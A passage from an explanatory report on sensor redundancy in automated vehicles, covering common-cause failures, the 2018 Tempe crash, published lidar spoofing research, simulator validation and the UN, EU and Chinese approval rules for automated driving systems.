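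Mobileye ran two test fleets, one with only cameras and one with only radar and lidar. In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at the same time. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* estimates that validation takes tens of thousands of hours, instead of hundreds of millions for a fused system.

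Two channels reduce misses only if either one can make the car brake, and that increases false alarms. With three sensors, unnecessary braking triples, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* (2025). Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but increases misses, as in SMIRK, where the filter for unfamiliar input could veto a correct detection. A majority vote balances the two errors, but it doesn't work if three systems propose turning left, turning right and going straight.

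For such decisions, Mobileye uses a primary system, a guardian that checks the primary's answer, and a fallback that takes over if the guardian rejects it. A wrong answer gets through only if two of the three fail, for example if the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its answer. The combined error is again proportional to *p*² if the failures are independent.

### What a 1% overlap does

Suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel. Reliability engineers call these common-cause failures. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, a shared failure occurs once in a million hours. Coincidences between unrelated failures add only one in 100 million. The table shows the average time between joint failures for different overlaps:

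| Share of failures with a common cause | Each channel fails once in 10,000 hours | Each channel fails once in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million hours | 10 billion hours |
| 0.01% | 50 million hours | 900 million hours |
| 0.1% | 9 million hours | 99 million hours |
| 1% | 1 million hours | 10 million hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours | 1 million hours |

In a fleet of a million cars on the road at once, a 1% overlap means one joint failure every hour instead of one every 100 hours. Making both channels ten times more reliable reduces joint failures a hundredfold if the channels fail independently, but only tenfold if common causes dominate. With a 1% overlap, *c* is about 100 for the original channels and about 1,000 for the improved ones, so developers need to remeasure it as the detectors improve.

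The figure of 100 million hours also depends on treating failures in the same hour as simultaneous. If independent failures lasted only a second, they would overlap about once in 180 billion hours. Failures with a common cause coincide however short they are, so the million hours in the table would not change.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives nearly the same formula, with the correlation between the two channels' failures in place of the shared percentage. In its most favourable estimate, showing directly that perception is much safer than a human driver would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent subsystems reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between their failures raises it to 37 billion.

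### Shared weather

Radar and cameras have quite different weaknesses, since bad weather affects cameras and irrelevant metal objects confuse radar. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argue that the errors differ. A camera misses objects in fog, whereas a lidar may report false objects because droplets reflect its light. They add that such false objects would make the car slow down, which makes any remaining error less dangerous.

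This is only partly convincing, because fog also weakens the lidar's echoes from real objects. In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, an object 80 metres away keeps about 20% of its contrast in a camera image. A laser pulse crosses the fog twice, so if its light fades at the same rate, only about 4% of the usual echo returns. Both sensors could then miss the same distant pedestrian. Adding radar to the lidar channel helps, although a person returns a much weaker radar echo than a car does.

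Multiplying the channels' average failure rates can understate how often they fail together, even if the channels never influence each other, because the same weather can affect both. Suppose that each of two channels fails once in 10,000 hours on average, but only in fog, and that 1% of driving hours are foggy. Each channel then fails once in 100 foggy hours. If the failures are independent within those hours, both channels fail together once in 10,000 foggy hours, or once in a million hours of all driving. Multiplying the overall averages would give once in 100 million hours, which is 100 times too optimistic. Testers should therefore multiply the failure rates within each weather condition and then average the results over all driving hours.

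### Shared training data and labels

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how often pairs of neural networks make errors on the same images, using two public collections of small pictures, one of handwritten letters and one of animals and vehicles. When both networks were trained on the same data, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 on the letters and about 0.74 on the other pictures. Giving the two networks different training images reduced the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the networks' design or starting weights made almost no difference.

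On the letters, each of the most diverse networks was wrong about 10% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 1.1% of images. Their errors had a correlation of 0.58, which means both were wrong on about 6.5%, so the second network was right on fewer than four in ten of the images the first got wrong. Training the networks to make different mistakes reduced the average correlation to zero but made each network less accurate.

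Errors coincided most on images the networks were confident about, where the correlation was close to 1. Wrong labels may explain this. If an annotator has labelled a clear "A" as an "H", two good networks will both answer "A", and both answers will count as errors. Shared labels could also hide failures in a vehicle's detectors. If annotators use the camera image to draw boxes for both the camera and the lidar, a person who is invisible in that image may have no box in either dataset. Testers would then not count a miss if either detector failed to find that person.

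To imitate different sensors, Gottschalk and colleagues showed networks three-dimensional digits from up to five directions. This reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more effectively, but not enough to cut test data as much as independent errors would. The measured values don't apply to real vehicles, because a radar and a camera differ far more than two views of a digit. The experiments do show that training networks separately is not enough to make their errors independent.

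### Shared software and missing capabilities

Some faults affect several sensors through the software that handles their data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists frozen frames, delays and incorrect calibration as examples. The software uses calibration to determine where each sensor points, so an error of one degree makes an object 50 metres away appear almost 90 centimetres to one side. The sensor still seems to work normally, so fusion software that gives less weight to poor data may not detect the error.

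Engineers can prevent many hardware and software faults from spreading by isolating computers and programs from each other. It is harder to separate the limitations of systems that work as designed. Werling and colleagues point out that using sensors that work on different principles reduces the influence of common factors but can't eliminate it, so a risk assessment has to model how the sensors' failures depend on each other.

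The channels may also be unable to do the same job. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors. A lidar may find a pedestrian as well as a camera does, but it can't tell which traffic light is lit or correct a camera that misreads an altered speed-limit sign. For such tasks, either the second channel must use another source, such as a map, or the camera's detector must be reliable enough on its own. Coverage also varies by direction. A vehicle with three kinds of sensor at the front may have only cameras covering part of its side.

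### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The vehicle was a modified Volvo with one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras for the automated system. The NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructed the last seconds from the system's records, which reported no sensor failures:

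| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, detected by radar | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, detected by lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
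| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The radar detected Herzberg when the car was roughly 110 metres away, travelling at 44 mph. The system's design limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to increase only gradually. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The radar had first detected an object three and a half seconds before that point.

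The error was in the software that combined and interpreted the measurements. Each time the system changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Without them, it could not detect that Herzberg was moving across the road, and it treated her either as stationary or as traffic in the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

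Multiplying the radar's failure rate by the lidar's would not have measured this risk, because both sensors had detected the pedestrian. For this encounter, the sensors would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that counted any detected object as found, but zero on one that required the label "pedestrian".

Uber also made the car wait one second before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. The operator was supposed to step in during that second, but Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device. The records show that she looked down for about five of the last six seconds.

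The Volvo had its own emergency-braking system, a largely separate channel, but it was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies feared that the two systems' radars would interfere, and the brake controller had no rule for conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the others. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they may overstate the benefit.

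According to Fortune, Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's own assessment, but it fits the timeline of the crash.

Separate world models, as in Mobileye's design, might have helped, because a tracking error in one need not occur in the other. They would not have helped if both teams had assumed that pedestrians use crosswalks. The crash shows that developers have to look for common causes in the requirements, tracking and braking rules as well as in the sensors, although one crash in a development vehicle can't show how common such errors are.

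### Attacks on lidar and on fused sensors

An attacker can choose when the sensors fail, so multiplying their natural failure rates gives a poor estimate of the risk from attacks. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025) that a roadside device can disable a moving car's lidar. An infrared camera finds the lidar by the light it emits, a motor aims the device, and lasers send false pulses that overwrite the real echoes. Earlier experiments had worked only at speeds up to about 5 km/h and distances up to about 15 metres.

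The team drove a car towards a pedestrian who stood beside the lane, starting the attack from about 110 metres away. When the car travelled at 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian in at least 96% of measurements until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly its braking distance, excluding reaction time. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian in 76% to 100% of measurements over the same range.

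Some newer lidars vary the interval between their pulses to recognise their own echoes. The team adapted the attack to one of these and reported 100% success at 60 km/h down to 40 metres, but only 50% between 20 and 30 metres. Even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that distance, so the attack had no visible effect there. At 40 to 50 metres, where the detector normally found the pedestrian 70% of the time, the attack had a clear effect.

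In a separate test, a small automated vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car when it wasn't under attack, but ran into it at 5 km/h when it was. Its obstacle detection used only lidar, so the crash doesn't show that the attack would defeat a vehicle with a separate camera channel. Sato and colleagues still consider sensor fusion far from sufficient as a defence, partly because other researchers have attacked cameras, radars and ultrasonic sensors. A second channel is much more useful if the vehicle can detect that the first has failed, and Sato and colleagues think that a car could recognise this attack by its random pattern of points and slow down.

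Like lasers, deliberate electromagnetic interference can threaten a lidar. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that it can disrupt the lidar's internal circuits, even in devices that have passed strict electromagnetic compatibility tests. Developers would need to test whether the same source also disturbs the radar, the cameras or the computer the sensors share.

Attackers can also make false data from one sensor agree with genuine data from another. *Inside Autonomous Vehicles* describes an attack that adds false lidar points within a chosen area of the camera's view. Fusion software can usually reject lidar points that don't match the camera image, but these points do match it. A camera image gives an object's direction much more accurately than its distance, so false points in the same direction as a real car can seem to belong to it while putting it at the wrong distance. Checking the sensors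 against each other therefore doesn't reveal the attack, even though the camera and its detector are working correctly.

### Redundancy evidence before release

Developers first have to show whether each channel alone can detect the danger early enough for the car to respond, for each kind of object, direction and driving condition. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000 hours, each channel needs about 30,000 hours without a failure. As with stop signs, developers should count whole encounters instead of frames.

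They then need to measure the overlap, which takes far more data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of camera failures also affect the radar-lidar channel, they need about 300 independent camera failures, and the radar-lidar channel must have worked in all of them. At one camera failure in 10,000 hours, collecting these takes 3 million hours. The original claim of about one joint failure in 100 million hours requires an overlap of 0.01% or less. Showing that takes 30,000 camera failures, or 300 million hours, which is as long as testing the complete vehicle would take. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the statistics of correlation.

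Separate test fleets can't show how often both channels fail together, however many hours they drive. If one car has only cameras and another has only radar and lidar, developers can't tell from any encounter whether both channels would have failed. They have to record both channels in the same vehicle, as Mobileye's later prototypes could do, and keep each channel's output from before fusion.

Developers can find failures faster by staging difficult encounters, such as people in dark clothing in fog at night. They can measure how often the sensors' failures overlap in each condition and weight the results by how often that condition occurs in the ODD. This requires less driving, but it relies on the staged encounters resembling real ones and can't reveal a common cause of failure that nobody thought to stage.

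Common-cause failures in software are easier to test for. Engineers can freeze frames, delay one sensor, shift the calibration or change an object's label every few frames, then check whether the car still brakes. Changing the label would have exposed the tracking problem in Tempe. Attack tests should target both channels at once, including their shared computer, and check that the vehicle slows down when it loses a channel.

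If developers recorded 300 camera failures and the other detector failed during none of them, and if each detector failed no more than once in 10,000 hours, they could support a joint failure rate of about one in a million hours. Even this weaker result would be valuable, since Weast puts human drivers at one injury accident in 50,000 hours. But it is still about 100 times worse than the rate expected if the detectors failed independently, and developers would need separate evidence of each detector's reliability.

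## What UN Regulation No. 185 asks before release

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems (ADS). An assessor judges the manufacturer's safety case for the whole vehicle, including recall figures, simulator results and redundancy calculations. The rules set no maximum miss rate for pedestrians.

### One set of requirements, two treaties

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known as WP.29, adopted two texts because its members belong to different treaties. According to the security company AUTOCRYPT, in *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), both contain the same technical requirements:

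| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| How it works | An authority approves a vehicle type, and other participating countries recognise the approval | Each country writes the requirements into its own law, with type-approval or self-certification |
| Status in December 2026 | Not yet in force | Adopted, but each country still has to act on it |

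No authority can grant an approval under Regulation No. 185 before the end of January 2027, because a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from July 30, 2026 to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives the expected entry into force as about a month after the vote, which is too early for this regulation.

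The GTR gives countries more freedom. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country should begin incorporating all or part of the GTR into national law, but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

Both texts have five parts that bear on the detector:

| Part | What the manufacturer provides | What an assessor could learn about the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Audited processes for the whole life of the ADS | Who approves new training data and new weights |
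| Test environments | Evidence that simulations and physical tests are credible | Whether simulated misses predict real ones |
| Safety case | An argument that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk | Which miss rate the vehicle can tolerate, and why |
| Confirmatory tests | Access for checks of selected claims | Whether the detector copes with the assessor's scenarios |
| In-service monitoring | Reports on performance after release | Which failures the earlier tests overlooked |

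The guidance for applying these parts is unfinished. Experts revised it in September 2026, and WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The guidance explains the requirements and suggests suitable evidence, but it can't add obligations.

### From the vehicle to the detector

Regulation No. 185 applies to the system that performs the whole driving task. The law firm Shoosmiths, in *UN automated driving regulation*, notes that the task includes perception, so an assessor may examine the detector.

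The ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A guidance proposal from July 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, lets manufacturers explain how they interpret this comparison and favours no single approach.

The choice affects what the detector has to do. A convincing safety case would need both a detection distance and a limit on how often the detector may miss somebody. A manufacturer that compares reaction times gets only the distance. At 50 km/h, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 26 metres. A computer that reacts in 0.11 seconds and brakes equally hard stops in less than 14, so it can match the driver even if it detects a pedestrian 12 metres later. A manufacturer that compares injury rates instead can get a tolerable miss rate but no detection distance.

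The regulation sets few fixed thresholds. In March 2026, Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The drafters had not settled which objects count as road users. An expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals, whose behaviours the draft already listed in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether including them would require vehicles to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision.

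An assessor doesn't need a special rule about detectors to ask hard questions about them, because the questions follow from the claims in the safety case. Suppose the safety case claims that a robotaxi avoids pedestrians on unlit streets at up to 50 km/h. The assessor could ask how early the vehicle must detect them, and in what share of encounters the detector was too late at the confidence threshold used in the car. Averages would not be enough, so the assessor could request separate figures for children, road workers and people in dark clothes. The assessor could also ask whether the tests used the production computer and the current weights, and how often the radar found people whom the camera missed.

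The assessor can then check some answers with confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the European Commission's proposed guidance on choosing the test scenarios, which depend on the feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may base the choice on claims in the safety case, run the scenarios virtually, and set them inside, at the edge of or outside the ODD. For example, an assessor who had read SMIRK's safety case could place a road worker in front of the car.

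These tests can expose common failures but are unlikely to expose rare ones. If the detector misses a certain kind of pedestrian half the time, five runs have a 97% chance of showing at least one miss. If it misses one in 10,000, the chance is 0.05%. Assessors therefore learn most by testing where the manufacturer's evidence is weakest, and they have to judge a claimed low miss rate mainly from the manufacturer's own data.

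The text also has gaps. In September 2026, Britain listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Two assessors could reasonably fill such gaps differently.

### Suppliers and systems without a detector

A carmaker may buy the detector or the entire ADS from a supplier. Britain and its approval authority have begun to consider approving an ADS on its own, as a separate technical unit, under Regulation No. 185. In their paper, they expect this to avoid repeating the assessment for every vehicle type, but warn that suppliers may withhold information and that legal responsibility may become unclear.

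Even then, the approval would cover the ADS, not the detector. A supplier might show that its detector finds pedestrians at 60 metres with a camera 1.4 metres above the road. A carmaker that mounts the camera in a van at 2.2 metres, behind a different windscreen, would need new evidence. The British paper therefore suggests validating the system in vehicles, whoever holds the approval.

End-to-end systems, such as the single network that drove the model car, may have no detector to examine. Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether these systems need their own requirements, because their decisions are hard to trace and reproduce. If the model outputs no boxes, an assessor couldn't ask for its detection recall. The assessor would have to rely on how the car drives, which requires more testing because many different internal errors can cause the same swerve or missed stop.

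### An EU test with a declared smallest pedestrian

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own rules for fully automated vehicles and addresses the detector more explicitly. It defines operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from, among other things, "false/missed detection", fog, shadows and sunlight. In the application, the manufacturer describes the sensors and the system's basic performance in detecting objects. The manufacturer also fills in the entry for acceptance criteria, so it makes the first proposal for what performance is sufficient.

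An amendment from March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds detection tests for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The manufacturer declares a "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. Testers place this object in the car's path at eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve, in a parking space, and at the top and bottom of ramps. The car must stop, then continue once the path is clear.

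The definition is somewhat circular, because a manufacturer whose detector misses toddlers could declare a taller child. Other provisions limit this. The car must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, and the approval authority sets the pass criteria and can demand extra conditions. An authority that knows families use the car park could require a toddler-sized dummy.

The eight locations vary the geometry but not the dummy's appearance or the light. If the car stops once at each location, the eight trials support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 31%, and even that assumes they were a random sample. Evidence about rare failures would have to come from elsewhere in the safety case. That evidence matters more than before because the amendment was a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year for this feature.

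The amendment also makes carmakers extend their safety management to suppliers, for example through contracts or clear interfaces. A carmaker that buys a detector could use such a contract to require notice of every retraining and access to the test results.

### Assessing a simulator step by step

Manufacturers will produce much of their evidence in simulation, so the UN rules require credible test environments. The third annex of the EU regulation sets out a procedure for this, which the 2026 amendment left unchanged. UN Regulation No. 171, on assistance systems that a driver supervises, contains similar principles. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has added technical guidance to its interpretation of the EU rules.

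A toolchain is all the models and programs that together produce a simulated test. The EU procedure assesses it on five properties: what it can do, how accurate it is, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits the purpose. These would apply, for example, to a simulator that a manufacturer uses to test a pedestrian detector on city streets at night.

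The first step concerns management. The manufacturer records the software versions, the team's experience and the origin of the data. For a detector, the assessor should check whether the same recordings were used both to build the simulator and to train the detector. If so, the detector may do well in simulation because it was trained on those streets.

The manufacturer next describes what the simulator is for, what it assumes and what it can't reproduce. A simulator might be valid for dry streets with working lamps but not for wet asphalt, glare or people carrying umbrellas. This step also covers how much harm an error in the simulator could cause. A simulator that only helps to find difficult scenarios doesn't need to be as accurate as one whose passes count as evidence of safety.

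Verification then checks that the software calculates what its designers intended. This doesn't require real pedestrians. If a camera's focal length is 2,000 pixels, a person 1.75 metres tall should appear 70 pixels high at 50 metres. A height of 80 pixels would reveal an error, and would probably make the person too easy to detect. The engineers also vary the inputs to find those that affect the result most. If 10% more headlamp light raises recall from 88% to 96%, for instance, they have to measure real headlamps carefully, but they don't need to refine the texture of the buildings if changing it has no effect.

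Validation compares simulated results with physical tests. The manufacturer chooses the performance measures and a tolerance, and has to justify both. A tolerance on detection rate can easily be too loose. If the detector finds 97% of pedestrians on the road and 99% in the simulator, the gap is only two percentage points, but the detector misses pedestrians three times as often on the road. For safety claims, the tolerance should therefore apply to the miss rate. Reliably checking for a difference of the size in this example takes roughly 770 independent encounters on the road and as many in the simulator. Even equal miss rates aren't sufficient, because the detector may miss different people in the simulator than on the road, as the comparisons of real and simulated scenes suggest.

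The manufacturer has to validate the simulator's parts as well as the whole. Suppose the simulated headlamps are too bright and the simulated camera is too noisy. The two errors may cancel out on the streets used for validation, so recall looks right. On a darker street they would no longer cancel out, and the simulator could be badly wrong.

Finally, the manufacturer estimates the remaining uncertainty. If validation can show only that simulated miss rates are correct to within a factor of three, and the simulated rate is one in 10,000, the manufacturer can claim a rate no better than three in 10,000. The authority can also repeat tests itself.

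A June 2026 proposal to amend the GTR, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. In its explanation of confirmatory testing, the Commission also expects virtual tests to stay within the toolchain's capabilities. An assessor could therefore refuse to accept simulated fog tests as evidence if the manufacturer had validated the simulator only in clear air.

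The rules still lack an agreed standard of accuracy. At a workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones in other UN regulations, participants worked from a British and EU proposal based on Regulation No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they did not settle the levels of credibility, the safety margins or the qualifications that authorities need. Leaving the qualifications open is a practical problem, because an assessor has to understand rendering, sensor physics and statistics to notice that a two-point tolerance allows a threefold difference in misses.

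### Finding defects after release

Under the UN rules, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles after release and report on them. They may use safety performance indicators, which include crashes and warning signs such as near misses. The European Commission tested two indicators on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that 88% of the time, the indicator shows higher risk for a randomly chosen crash than for a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving.

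Such indicators can fail to reveal a detector's mistakes. A vehicle that calculates time to collision from its own list of objects can't calculate it for a pedestrian the detector missed. If the pedestrian steps back in time, the near miss doesn't appear in the log. To find missed detections, the manufacturer would have to compare the detector's output with another source, such as lidar recordings or the output of a larger model run later on the camera images. The safety case could state in advance how many drives the manufacturer will check this way.

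The United States relies far more on oversight after release, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles without prior approval. NHTSA can investigate a suspected safety defect and seek a recall. In May 2024, the agency opened an investigation into Waymo's robotaxis after reports of collisions and unexpected behaviour. A year later, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because their software could let them drive into chains, gates and similar barriers. The company had counted 16 such collisions from 2022 to 2024, none with injuries. It had already updated the whole fleet by the end of December 2024, so the recall recorded a completed repair. NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025.

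The recall applied to the driving software as a whole. A car can hit a chain because the detector misses it, the tracker loses it, or the planner treats it as harmless, and the legal remedy is the same in each case. An approval authority might have found the problem before release, but only if someone had thought to test the car with a chain across a driveway. Any assessor can add that test now that the failure is public.

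In a second case, NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 into about 2.4 million Teslas with "Full Self-Driving" software, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to examine whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. In a European application, the manufacturer would have to address this question before release, as part of operational safety. The comparison is imperfect because Tesla's system requires a driver to supervise it, so UN Regulation No. 171 would apply instead of No. 185.

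Investigations cover driving on real roads, where vehicles meet conditions that no tester has imagined. But they start late, usually after crashes. Four crashes are enough to raise concern about a fleet of 2.4 million vehicles, but they can't show how often the cameras failed to detect people who were not hit.

The US government has not moved towards prior approval. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles. The agency is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing methods. The comment period runs until July 31, 2027. The GTR could still influence American practice, since a manufacturer that prepares a safety case for Europe can use the same evidence in the US.

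### China's standard and the UN's work on AI

China's mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, goes further than the UN text. It was published on July 30, 2026, and covers cars, buses and trucks at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, and Level 4, where nobody needs to be. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027 and to all types from July 1, 2028. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft GTR but contain additional and more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

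A separate UN group is preparing a reference document on AI in vehicles and plans to submit it to WP.29 in June 2027. So far it has collected definitions, examples of AI in use and literature on safety systems that contain AI. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers also adopt an AI management system, with controls on data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. The proposal is meant to avoid the need for test procedures for particular AI products and for new approvals when models are updated.

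This approach is appealing because developers may retrain a detector many times a year and an authority could not repeat a full approval each time. But good change control doesn't show that the new weights still detect the pedestrians that the old ones detected. Authorities could accept updates without a new approval if the manufacturer reruns a fixed set of encounters and reports every person the old version detected but the new one misses. The EU rules already provide for a software identification number, which would let an authority match each report to the version in the car.

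### Who decides how much evidence is enough

There is a strong case for flexible detector requirements, because the tolerable miss rate depends on speed, the other sensors and how many pedestrians the vehicle meets. A recall of 99% at 80 metres would be irrelevant to a car that parks itself at walking pace, but might be far too low for a robotaxi that relies on cameras alone. A fixed test also gives developers an incentive to train for it. In its comments, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supports performance-based requirements for the GTR over prescriptive ones.

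The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, calls several of the GTR's concepts overly vague and wants clear, objective requirements. This is partly self-interest, because a company that certifies its own vehicles wants to know in advance what a court or regulator will accept. But the criticism is also fair, because the general duty to avoid unreasonable risk doesn't specify how much testing is enough. One assessor might accept 3,000 pedestrian encounters without a miss, while another might demand 30,000, which would lower the upper bound on the miss rate tenfold.

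Mutual recognition makes the difference more important. Once one country approves a vehicle under Regulation No. 185, other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to apply where the authority asks for the least, and pedestrians elsewhere bear the consequences. Cybersecurity approvals under UN Regulation No. 155 already have a partial remedy. Before a first approval, the authority uploads information to a shared database, and other authorities have 14 days to comment. The same happens when an authority changes its assessment methods or criteria. If authorities used a similar process to share their reasons for accepting the evidence for a detector, they could at least see large differences in what they accept.

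A common reporting format would help more than a common pass mark. Authorities could require every safety case to give the share of whole encounters in which the detector responded too late, with the number of independent encounters and the 95% bound, for each type of pedestrian and lighting condition. Each manufacturer would still argue for its own threshold, but an assessor could compare it with other applicants' thresholds. A safety case with only mAP, or only an average over millions of frames, would be incomplete.

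The UN still has time to add something like this, because its second-phase working group on automated driving has until January 2029 to deliver amendments. The group's first meeting begins in The Hague on December 7, 2026, and its likely topics include the safety case, the credibility of tests and end-to-end systems. Until November 2028, a parallel workshop will collect the experience of countries that apply the rules. The first approvals will therefore probably come before the amendments, and the evidence that authorities accept for those approvals may become the working standard for later applicants.
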